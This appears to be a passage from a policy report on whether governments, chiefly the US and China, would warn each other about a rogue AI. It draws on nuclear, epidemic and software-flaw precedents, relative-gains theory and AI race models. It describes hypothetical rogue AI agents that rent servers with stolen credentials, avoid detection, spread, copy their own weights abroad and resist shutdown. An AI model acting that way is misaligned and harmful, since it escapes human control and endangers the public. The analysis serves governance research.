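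The Politburo met on 6 October, the day the towline broke and K-219 sank. According to the minutes, published as the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Gorbachev asked what information the Americans could get by raising the wreck. Admiral Chernavin, the head of the navy, replied that the design was old and held no new secrets, though some punch cards might interest them. The crew had already removed the codes. Gorbachev also reported that Reagan had thanked Moscow for the information and that the Americans had offered help. He proposed telling them about the sinking in the same way.

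The K-219 case is only modest evidence that Moscow had become more open, because the Americans were likely to find out anyway, the secrets on board were old, and a summit was a week away. The same government might have behaved differently if its newest submarine had been in trouble under the Arctic ice.

Moscow also showed that a government can warn its rival promptly while still guarding what it can and shading the facts. Dobrynin suggested leaving ships at the site to stop the Americans from raising the wreck. Gorbachev wanted the announcement to rule out radioactive contamination, although Chernavin had just told the meeting to expect some, slowly and at great depth.

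### SARS, 2002–03

China's concealment of SARS, a new and often deadly respiratory disease, lasted much longer. The first known case occurred in the southern province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002 (Chan, Chen and Xu, *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, 2010). In late January health experts sent the province a report marked "top secret". For three days nobody authorised to open it was available, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Chinese rules treated any outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the Ministry of Health announced it, so Guangdong could not discuss the report with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong. On 21 February an infected traveller from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and the virus began to spread around the world.

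The ministry did inform the World Health Organization (WHO) in February, but it gave the impression that the outbreak was under control and shared little more until April. Provincial officials worried about the local economy. National leaders were preparing for parliament's annual session in March, which would install a new government.

Officials also hid the outbreak from their own superiors. Beijing's city government concealed its extent from the party leadership, and military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April a cabinet meeting under Premier Wen Jiabao declared SARS under effective control, based on a ministry briefing. If China's leaders had wanted to warn Washington that week, they would have sent false reassurance in good faith. A warning about a rogue AI could fail in the same way if a developer or a provincial regulator played down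 what had happened.

The reversal came after others had exposed the outbreak. People in Guangdong sent each other text messages about a "deadly flu", and foreign newspapers reported the cover-up. The WHO issued a global alert in March and advised against travel to Guangdong and Hong Kong on 2 April. A week later *Time* published a retired military surgeon's accusation that the health minister was lying. The party leadership ordered accurate reporting on 17 April, and three days later it dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor. The ministry's count of confirmed cases that day was nine times the previous day's, according to Chan and colleagues. They cite an Asian Development Bank estimate that SARS cost China $6.1 billion.

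The government then disciplined nearly 1,000 officials for their handling of the disease. That made hiding an outbreak riskier, but the chapter in *Learning from SARS* argues that holding officials personally responsible for local cases also gave them a new reason to lie. *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics* notes that Hong Kong reported its cases more freely than the mainland and still faced heavy criticism from politicians and the press.

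One sign that the lesson went beyond disease came on 2 May 2003, when Chinese state media reported a submarine accident that had killed 70 people the month before. The report broke sharply with the usual secrecy about military disasters.

### The treaties that followed

On 14 May 1986, Gorbachev gave a speech calling for an international system for reporting reactor accidents, according to a US diplomatic cable in the Reagan Library's *Chernobyl' Update* (1986). In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House rejected the accusations he had made against the West in that speech but supported prompt reporting. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, a week before the explosion on K-219.

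The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, text reproduced by the Centre for International Law) sets several conditions for the duty to notify. The accident must involve a facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control, such as a reactor, a waste site or a shipment of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could matter for another country's radiation safety.

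The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly provide further details, including the cause, the amount and type of radioactive material, weather conditions and the likely course of the release. The state need only share the information it has, and may give an "assumed" cause if it has not established the real one. Each member must have a contact point available around the clock.

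The list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, so reporting an accident with a warhead is voluntary. The Convention would not clearly have covered K-219, whose accident began in a missile tube and apparently posed little danger to any other country. The duty also falls on the state responsible for the accident, not on whoever detects it. Sweden would not have had to tell anyone what its samplers had found. Under a similar rule for AI, a US agency that found a Chinese model on the rented servers would not have to warn anyone.

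It is hard to judge how well states have obeyed the Convention, because each decides whether its own accident could matter abroad. A state that doesn't report a borderline release can argue that it had no duty to. Another member could take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out of both when they join.

Chinese law had not listed SARS as a disease that officials had to report. The outbreak led the World Health Assembly to call for a revision of the International Health Regulations in May 2003. The revised Regulations, which date from 2005, avoid that problem by covering any event that may amount to an international public health emergency, whatever its cause. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an event, according to the text quoted by Global Health Rights.

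But the 24 hours begin only when the government has completed its assessment, and the article sets no deadline for that. A government that prefers not to know can therefore delay the assessment. Russia and the United States were among the countries that proposed a 48-hour limit, according to a WHO (2023) compilation of proposed amendments. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if the time limit for warning began only when officials had "confirmed" a loss of control.

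### The dispute over COVID-19

COVID-19 was the hardest test of the Regulations, and the first news of it came from a local government's public notice rather than a formal message to the WHO. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021). The WHO's epidemic intelligence service also saw a media report about the cases on ProMED, an international disease-alert system.

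In a 2020 report, the Republican minority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused China's leaders of deliberately and repeatedly violating the Regulations, and said Beijing had temporarily withdrawn its claim to have notified the WHO on 31 December. An independent international panel was milder, finding that the Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January (ABC17 News, *China and WHO acted too slowly to contain Covid-19, says independent panel*). China replied that its measures had been forceful and a contribution to the world, and asked for a more balanced assessment (Health Policy Watch, *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*).

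Much of the concealment seems to have been local. Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, sees a pattern of cover-up and inaction similar to the one during SARS, but with local leaders and health authorities playing a larger part. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* says that the province around Wuhan recorded no new infections from 11 to 15 January, and that its silence misled the national health commission. It also cites a model that estimated 1,723 infections on 12 January, when the official count was 41. That gap is weaker evidence of concealment, because doctors miss many cases of any new disease.

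Experts disagree about whether the Regulations were at fault. A Lancet paper co-written by members of the panel's secretariat argued that the reporting duties were too vague, according to The Independent Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021). Others think the rules were adequate but many governments only partly applied or ignored them. The two views are compatible, since a vague rule is easier to ignore. Either way, a legal duty to report did not ensure prompt reporting when officials had strong reasons to delay.

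### Would others find out anyway?

In these cases, governments tended to speak up when others had found out or were about to. Concealment is less attractive when it is likely to fail, and a simple calculation shows how much less.

Let D be the harm from everything that a full warning would reveal, and S the extra penalty for being caught hiding it. A government that stays silent loses D + S if others find out, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. On these terms it should warn when D is less than p(D + S), which is when p is greater than D/(D + S). If S is as large as D, the chance of discovery must be above one half. If a stripped-down warning does only a quarter of the harm, that threshold falls to one in eight. The calculation leaves out the damage that a warning would prevent at home, which favours warning, and any gain from the rival's losses, which favours silence.

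For a rogue AI, p is probably lower than it was for Chernobyl. Nobody can hide a radioactive cloud, and its contents show what kind of accident produced it. Swedish experts needed about three hours to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union. An AI renting servers can behave like any other customer and may be trying to avoid notice. Of the three victims in 2026, only Hugging Face seems to have recognised AI agents at work, and it could not tell whose model they ran on. If Beijing finds a rogue AI but cannot tell where it came from, Washington has less reason to fear the consequences of having kept quiet.

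The chance of discovery also rises as the AI acquires resources. It is low while the AI is renting a few servers and paying on time, but high once it breaks into a well-defended company, disrupts a service or leaves large bills unpaid. A government is therefore most tempted to keep quiet at the early stage, when a warning would be most useful.

Secrets may still come out later, through server logs, employees or parliamentary inquiries. Outside researchers made the wiki incident public more than two months after the agents had almost stopped. But an official deciding whether to send a warning may discount a scandal a year away, especially if engineers promise to fix the problem within days.

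Each government can make the other's silence riskier by improving its own monitoring. Sweden identified a Soviet accident within hours because it already had air samplers to detect nuclear tests. If Chinese cloud companies became good at spotting AIs that rent servers with stolen credentials, and at identifying the model, American officials would have to assume that Beijing would soon find the servers a rogue American model was using. The same holds for American cloud companies and officials in Beijing. Either government can start without the other's agreement.

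## When would a government gain by staying silent?

Suppose the rogue AI in the earlier example now has 900 rented servers in China and only 100 in the United States. An American official could argue against warning Beijing even if the message revealed nothing sensitive. The AI is costing Chinese companies money and keeping Chinese security staff busy, and Chinese AI developers may have to take machines offline for weeks. The United States would then make a relative gain, an advantage that comes from losing less than its rival.

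Intelligence agencies might stay silent so they could exploit the AI's break-in. If the AI entered a Chinese network through an unknown software flaw, American spies could use the same flaw until a warning led China to fix it. Chinese investigators who found traces of the spying would probably blame the AI.

The argument against staying silent is that whatever the AI gains in China makes it more dangerous in the United States. A server in Shanghai can attack a hospital in Ohio about as easily as a server in Virginia can, and the AI can use money stolen from a Chinese company to rent machines in Texas. If American companies cut off their 100 servers, the copies on the other 900 can come back with new names and credentials.

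That reply is strong when much of the danger to Americans comes through China. It is weaker if the AI depends on software that only Chinese companies use. It is also weaker if the AI has already spread to fifty countries, because removing it from China alone would then do little to protect Americans.

### The debate over relative gains

Scholars of international relations debated this kind of reasoning in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco made the pessimistic case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was defending realism, a school of thought which stresses that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their promises. A state must therefore worry that its partner will use today's gains against it tomorrow. On this view, a state will reject an arrangement that would make it much better off if it expects its partner to gain even more.

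Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the formula that Grieco used. Let V be a state's own payoff, W its partner's payoff, and k its sensitivity to the gap between them. The state's utility is then:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Lieshout's example, an arrangement gives one state 25 units and its partner 60. By Grieco's verbal argument, the first state should refuse because its partner gains 35 more. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state should accept. Lieshout treats this as a defect in the formula. It could also be a reason to prefer the formula to the verbal argument, since a state can dislike its rival's gains and still accept some arrangements that give the rival more.

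Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for a rogue AI, is that Grieco compares the two partners' gains with each other but neglects what happens to a state that refuses to cooperate. A state may hate that an ally gains far more from an alliance, and still join it if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Similarly, an American official who resents helping China should still compare the outcome of a warning with what the AI will do if nobody in China stops it.

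Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that they matter much less among more than two. If the United States and China both suffer because neither warned the other, India, Russia and the European Union gain on both of them. However, officials in Washington and Beijing tend to describe AI as a contest between two countries, and people who see it that way have less reason to be reassured by Snidal's argument.

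Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier writers had traced it to states' preferences. The important constraint in Powell's model is how much states would lose by fighting. When those losses would be small enough to make war a real option, a state has to worry that its partner will turn a gain into military strength. When they would be very large, it can worry less. American officials would therefore probably care more about China's losses from a rogue AI during a crisis over Taiwan than in a quiet year, even if the AI were the same.

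A warning can reduce both countries' losses at once, whereas in a border dispute, one side's land is land the other side lacks. Only the border dispute fits the argument of a 2024 blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, that contrasting absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals because any division of a good is relative.

### A simple rule

A government could weigh these considerations with the following rule. It should warn its rival if:

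q × b × (aH − gD) > C

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | The chance that the alarm is real |
| b | The chance that the rival acts on the warning |
| H | The government's own loss if the AI spreads |
| a | The cut in the government's own risk if the rival acts |
| D | The expected loss that the rival avoids by acting |
| g | The value the government places on each unit of the rival's loss |
| C | The cost of disclosure, such as lost secrets and embarrassment |

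The term aH is the loss the government can expect to avoid at home, and gD is the relative gain it gives up by helping its rival. Both depend on the alarm being real and the rival acting, so the rule multiplies their difference by q and b. The government bears C in any case, though C is smaller if the rival is likely to find out anyway.

This rule is a version of Grieco's formula. When the alarm is certain and the rival is sure to act, the government's own payoff is aH − C and the rival's is D. Putting these into the formula and rearranging gives the same rule, with g equal to k/(1 + k), so g stays below 1 however large k becomes.

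The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real rogue AI. If H is 1,000, a is 0.05, D is 200 and C is 20, the warning saves the government 50 units at home and saves its rival 200.

| Assumptions | Value of warning | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.1; the alarm is certain and the rival will act | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 | Warn |
| g rises to 0.2 | 50 − 40 = 10 | 20 | Stay silent |
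| g = 0.1, but the rival has only an even chance of acting | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 20 | Stay silent |
| g = 0.1 and the rival will act, but the alarm is only 60% certain | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 20 | Stay silent |
| The same, with a stripped-down warning that costs 5 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 5 | Warn |

Modest rivalry is enough to change the decision, because the rival has four times as much to gain from the warning. The tipping point is a g of 0.15, at which the government would accept a loss of one unit to make its rival lose about seven. At a g of 0.25, the two terms in the brackets cancel, and the government would not send even a free warning.

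Doubt about whether the alarm is real has a similar effect. If the rival is sure to act and g is 0.1, a warning is justified only if the alarm is at least two-thirds likely to be real, because the loss from disclosure, 20, is two-thirds of 30. If the rival has only an 80 per cent chance of acting, the required probability rises to five-sixths. If the rival's chance of acting is below two-thirds, even certainty about the AI does not justify a warning. If the loss from disclosure falls to 5 and the rival is sure to act, a one-in-six chance that the alarm is real is enough.

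The most important number may be a, the share of the danger at home that the rival could remove. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the warning would save 100 units at home, and the government should warn even with g at 0.3. Officials who differ over whether to tell Beijing might therefore resolve more of their disagreement by studying where the AI keeps its money and servers than by arguing about how much to fear China.

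### The cost of waiting for certainty

If analysts are 70 per cent sure that the alarm is real, a warning sent now is worth 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1, which makes it only slightly better for the government than silence. Suppose one more day of work would settle the matter. By waiting, the government would avoid the 20-unit loss from disclosure if the alarm proved false, but the AI would be acquiring more resources all day.

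If the delay reduces the warning's effect by a tenth, waiting is the better choice. A warning about a real AI would still be worth 27, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.7 × (27 − 20) = 4.9, compared with 1 from warning immediately. If the delay halves the effect, the warning is worth only 15 by the time the analysts are certain. That is less than the 20 the government would lose by sending it, so the government never does.

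In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the warning's effect by less than about 29 per cent. If the analysts begin 90 per cent sure, the limit falls to about 7 per cent. If the AI doubled its servers every 12 hours, the loss from waiting could easily exceed either limit. The government could instead send the server addresses at once, with a plain statement of doubt, and send the details later.

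### Repeated dealings

The rule so far doesn't account for future warnings. The next rogue AI might do most of its damage in the United States, and Chinese officials might be the first to notice it.

In the example where g is 0.2, sending the warning leaves the government 10 units worse off, so it should stay silent if it ignores the effect on future warnings. But a warning from the rival would save the government 200 units, less 10 for the rival's own benefit of 50, for a net gain of 190. The government should therefore send the warning if doing so raises the chance of receiving one later by more than 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent. If officials count a future benefit at only half its value, the threshold rises to about 11 per cent.

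With these numbers the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, but both do better if both warn than if both keep quiet. With g at 0.1 there is no dilemma, because each gains by warning whatever the other does. Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Here they still matter, because one side benefits so much more than the other from each warning. Supporters of racing to develop AI tend to treat AI development as a whole as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country must race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it brings so much risk and makes rivals so much more likely to race.

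The prospect of future dealings can influence what governments do now only if each can tell whether the other kept its side of the bargain. Lieshout argues that cooperation is easier in groups small enough for members to notice when someone fails to perform. Even with only two governments, however, it is hard to notice that a warning was never sent. Washington could say that it had not known, and the incidents of 2026 would make that easy to believe.

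Repetition also affects b, because a record of accurate warnings makes the next one more credible. But some officials may believe that the current contest over AI will permanently decide which country leads, which would give them little reason to build goodwill for the future. Governments that do expect a long relationship may bargain harder over its terms because they will have to live with them, and this could delay any agreement on when a warning is due.

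### What the rule leaves out

Governments are made up of agencies with different interests. An intelligence agency may bear nearly all of C, because it loses its sources, while hospitals and banks bear most of H. If the agency gets only a tenth of the benefit at home, it weighs a gain of 5 against a cost of 20 and opposes the warning, even when the country would gain 50. It may also be the only agency that knows about the AI. The decision then depends on whether it has to tell anyone else. In China, a provincial regulator who fears punishment could be in the same position.

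The rule also assumes that the rival's action would help. If Chinese companies shut down their servers clumsily, the AI might spread to machines that nobody is monitoring. A Chinese agency might also keep a copy for study. In either case, *a* could be close to zero or even negative.

The two countries' losses are also linked. If a rogue AI closed Chinese ports for a week, American importers would suffer too. Part of D therefore belongs in H, and an official who leaves it out will overestimate what the United States gains by keeping quiet.

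Finally, the rule averages over outcomes. If the AI might destroy both countries, H is so large that the other terms hardly matter, and neither government would survive such an outcome to benefit from a stronger relative position. This favours warning. But if officials applied the same reasoning to every weak alarm, they would send a warning for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the other government would soon stop reading them.

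### Secret software flaws

Governments have long made a similar choice about software flaws. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw can tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, including rivals. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, which leaves its own citizens exposed as well.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose newly discovered security flaws or keep them secret. A board of officials from several departments, including the intelligence agencies, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it is for intelligence and other operations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. Involving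 several departments partly addresses the problem of an agency considering only what it would lose itself. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which has much to lose from disclosure, runs the board's secretariat.

EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows, shows how secrecy can go wrong. The NSA used it for more than five years, former officials told The Washington Post in 2017. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

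On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread, locking people's files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and the program also hit universities and petrol stations in China. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

The rule fits this history fairly well. While the NSA believed that nobody else had the tool, telling Microsoft seemed to offer little extra safety at home and would have meant losing a valuable source of intelligence. The theft made the danger at home much greater and the secret much less valuable, and the agency then told Microsoft. The value of b also mattered, because many organisations had not installed Microsoft's fix when WannaCry struck, almost two months after its release.

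Both sides may also exploit the same flaw. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group widely linked to China had used versions of NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools after observing an attack that used them. American spies who followed a rogue AI into a Chinese network would run a similar risk, because either China or the AI might observe their tools and copy them.

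China, by contrast, requires a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, under rules that took effect in September 2021. The rules also forbid people to share unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Late that year the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose staff had reported a severe flaw in a widely used program to its American-based maker without promptly telling the ministry. In 2023, researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that the ministry's system passed reports to bodies with ties to Chinese intelligence.

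If a Chinese engineer caught a rogue AI exploiting an unknown flaw in an American product, the engineer could tell the American company but not an American agency. The US government might hear about the flaw from the company without learning that an AI was exploiting it.

Both governments have thus accepted some danger at home in return for an advantage abroad. But the flaws they were dealing with might never have hurt anyone if nobody else had found them. A flaw that a rogue AI is using has already been found, so most of the case for secrecy disappears. The choice about EternalBlue was also whether to tell an American company, so it is weaker evidence of what officials would do if the first warning had to go to Beijing.

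### What a warning does to the race

A warning may also affect how recklessly the two sides compete, because it reveals how advanced a country's AI is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this competition. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

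When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is just low enough that the second team would gain nothing by taking greater risks to overtake it. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 gives a 70 per cent chance. Halving the enmity cuts that 70 per cent to 40 per cent.

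A warning might calm the race if it revealed a wide gap in capability, but make the race more dangerous if it revealed a narrow one. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If teams know their own capability, whether it is safer for them to know their rivals' as well depends partly on the enmity between them.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the team with the higher score doesn't always win. "Decisiveness" is the paper's term for how reliably a small lead brings victory. In this version, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. Cutting corners gains a team little when luck matters a lot, even if its rival is close, but two teams that know they are level will both cut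 corners if a tiny lead decides the race.

They give historical examples of each effect. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If Moscow had credibly shared the true number, it might have prevented a dangerous race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed Washington that a close rival was ahead, and a space race followed.

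The worst time for a government to reveal a rogue AI's abilities would therefore be when the two countries are nearly level in AI and officials believe a small lead will be decisive. Some officials in Washington and Beijing probably think this is the case now, which is another argument for a warning that reveals little about the model.

A government might also stay silent to protect a hidden lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down but can see each other's internal progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to break the agreement, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A warning about an unreleased model would shorten that delay. This would help sustain an agreement, but a government that valued its hidden lead would see it as a disadvantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk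 of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that racing will promote secrecy.

A government that warns its rival may also be admitting that one of its own developers was reckless, so it matters how people respond to a rival's recklessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If officials behaved similarly, news that an American developer had cut corners and lost control of an AI might encourage a Chinese developer to cut corners too. However, players in a game have much less to lose than governments, and a real accident might frighten a rival into taking more care.

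A government could try to offset the danger by offering something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a deal can sometimes last without outside enforcement. Warnings could be part of the exchange, although the model covers technical knowledge, not accidents.

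None of these models determines whether a government should warn its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what each state knows and leave the choice to disclose for future research. They also assume that a disaster hurts all states equally. Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as the worst outcome for everyone and do not consider teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A state cannot profit in either model from an accident that mainly hurts its rival, so neither can be used to study the temptation to let a rogue AI run loose in China.

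### Officials facing a rogue AI

The closest thing to a test with real officials comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the senior national security officials who advise the US president. They included current and former officials, as well as analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

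In the first half, a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Similar attacks were under way around the world. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

In all four runs, the players said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against the rogue AI. They wanted to cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. They also thought the two governments should set up a back channel beforehand, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger. This agreement is more impressive because the players had different backgrounds. In the third run, 11 of the 12 were analysts, while in the fourth all 11 were current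 or former government officials.

Before they knew the cause, the players were much less sure how to treat China. They would consider the attack an act of war if China had launched it, and would want to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They thought it would be very difficult to do this while seeking close cooperation against a rogue AI. Because their view of China depended on who or what was responsible, they wanted better tools for attribution. They also feared that China or others would take advantage of the crisis even if AI had caused it, and asked for ways to deter them.

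Under the rule, an official who suspects China will estimate a higher g and a lower q, the chance that a rogue AI is to blame. Both changes favour silence. A government might therefore be least willing to call Beijing in the first hours, when its analysts know least and the AI is easiest to contain.

The exercise is weaker evidence about an early warning. By the time the players learned of the rogue AI, it had attacked countries around the world, so they had little left to hide from Beijing and faced enormous danger at home. They never had to decide whether to reveal an American failure that was still secret or give up access to a Chinese network. They also had no real sources to lose, and there was no Chinese team to respond to them. Much of the planning for an AI emergency remains to be done. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how governments should respond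 to one among about 400 open research questions. A more revealing exercise would begin earlier, when the AI was running on a few hundred rented servers, most of them in China, and had not yet hurt anyone.

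## What changes if the rogue AI runs on stolen weights?

Suppose the agency tracing the rented servers identifies the model as American, and the developer replies that it never ran this copy. Somebody must have stolen the model weights. The developer cannot switch the system off because it does not control the servers. A government that reports the system may also have to explain how it found out.

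In the examples below, China steals the weights, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which leaves American spies less to steal. The reasoning would be much the same if the roles were reversed. There is no public evidence that either government has stolen the weights of a leading model.

### What only the developer knows

The developer has usually spent months testing the model, so its staff know what the model does well, how it behaves when it appears to be unobserved, and whether it resisted shutdown in tests. They also know the smallest set of machines that can run it, and defenders can use that to decide where to search first.

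The simplest way to help others recognise a copy is to share a file fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights. A Chinese cloud company could check its servers for that code without learning anything about how the model works. But changing a single weight changes the code, so the search would miss a copy that someone had retrained even slightly. A more robust method is to share a list of prompts to which the model gives unusual answers. Light retraining would probably leave most of those answers intact, but the list would reveal those quirks to the recipient.

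Hugging Face had to wait for OpenAI to identify the model that attacked it, which took ten days according to a report relayed by James (2026) in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A stolen copy would be harder to identify because the model's developer wouldn't have the agents' files to examine, as OpenAI did.

The originating state has good reasons to guard this knowledge. Test results would show the thief what the model can do, and a training method that made the model obedient would turn it from a danger into a useful product. Washington could share what helps to find and stop the copy and withhold what helps to run it, but some of the most valuable information does both. For example, knowing how the model reacts to losing a server would help someone shut it down or keep it running under control.

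### Four cases

| What has happened | Who knows what | What the sender must admit | Who would probably warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese agency steals an American model and its copy escapes | Beijing knows about the escape; the American developer knows the model | The theft | Nobody at first, then perhaps Beijing, without naming the model |
| Washington sees a stolen copy out of control in China | Washington knows the model and the place; Beijing may think all is well | That it was watching | Washington, but late |
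| Criminals steal the weights and lose control of the model | The developer knows the model; each government can see servers on its own territory | That a company failed to protect its model | Either government |
| The AI copies itself onto Chinese servers | Washington may know where it went; Beijing may know nothing | That an American company lost control | Washington, if it accepts that Beijing may keep the copy |

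### A Chinese agency loses its stolen copy

Exchanging information would help most in this case, because each side knows things the other doesn't. The Chinese agency knows when its copy escaped and how its engineers had altered it, and the American developer knows the original model.

Admitting the theft could bring sanctions and criminal charges. It could also lead the developer to discover how the agency that stole the weights got in, and the agency may still be using that access. The officials who know enough to propose a warning work for that same agency, and the Foreign Ministry, which would have to send the warning, may not know about the theft.

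But silence may not protect the agency for long. If the AI is running on American servers, its weights are stored there, and the developer may well recognise its own model. If Washington already knows about the theft, Beijing reveals little by admitting it. A developer that is good at detecting theft therefore leaves the thief with less to lose by giving a warning later.

A partial warning seems the most likely outcome. Beijing could send the Americans a list of servers used by an "unidentified" system without saying where the system came from. They would be angry when they worked that out, but they would still have the list.

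### Washington finds the copy in China

A developer can learn a lot about people who use its model through its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes requests that Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, secretly forwarded from its own customers to Anthropic's model Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. But a thief who has the weights can run the model on private machines, and the developer's logs won't record it. American officials would probably have learned of the stolen copy by spying on the data centre running it, and they could lose that access if they gave a warning.

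American officials would also struggle to make Beijing believe them. A government that has lost a valuable model wants the thief to delete it, whether or not it is dangerous, so Chinese officials would suspect a trick. The Americans could suggest prompts that expose the model's hidden behaviour and invite Chinese engineers to try them. That would be persuasive, but it would also teach the Chinese engineers something about supervising a stolen model.

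How much Washington must reveal depends on where the copy is. If it is still inside the thief's data centre, only the thief can stop it, so Washington must reveal enough to convince the thief. Once the copy has spread to ordinary commercial servers, a list of their addresses is most of what Washington needs to share. Washington is therefore tempted to wait until the copy spreads, when a warning would reveal less but also do less good.

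Beijing may also underestimate the danger of an escape. According to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, American delegates recently warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, to handle AI risks.

### Criminals take the weights

If criminals stole the weights, neither government has to admit to stealing them, and both countries are at risk. Karson and Koh's proposed channel would cover the uncontrolled spread of weights stolen by non-state actors, but they would send clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state elsewhere. They also note that after Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would discuss a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

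The nearest recent case is two October break-ins at Fireworks, an American company that provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group took billing information and secrets such as access keys. In the second break-in, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines through it, and took datasets and "other AI-related data". Greig does not report that weights were stolen, but the second break-in shows how a company can lose data through a supplier's machines.

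Criminals can often steal access to a model more easily than they can steal its weights. Anthropic found that one attacker had used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company that issued a key can cancel it, which nobody can do with a copy of the weights.

Telling criminals from spies may take time. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an operation's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI now gives individuals abilities that once required a skilled team. An early warning could attribute the theft to "unknown thieves", which would be accurate and less provocative than a guess.

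### The AI copies itself to China

A model could also steal its own weights without a human thief. If an American model copied itself onto servers in Shanghai, the United States would, by warning Beijing, reveal where to find a complete copy.

Chinese officials might prefer to keep the stolen weights. They could end the immediate danger by shutting down the servers and still store the file, since weights do nothing unless someone runs them. A careful investigator would also preserve a copy as evidence. Washington could ask Beijing to delete every copy but could not check that it had.

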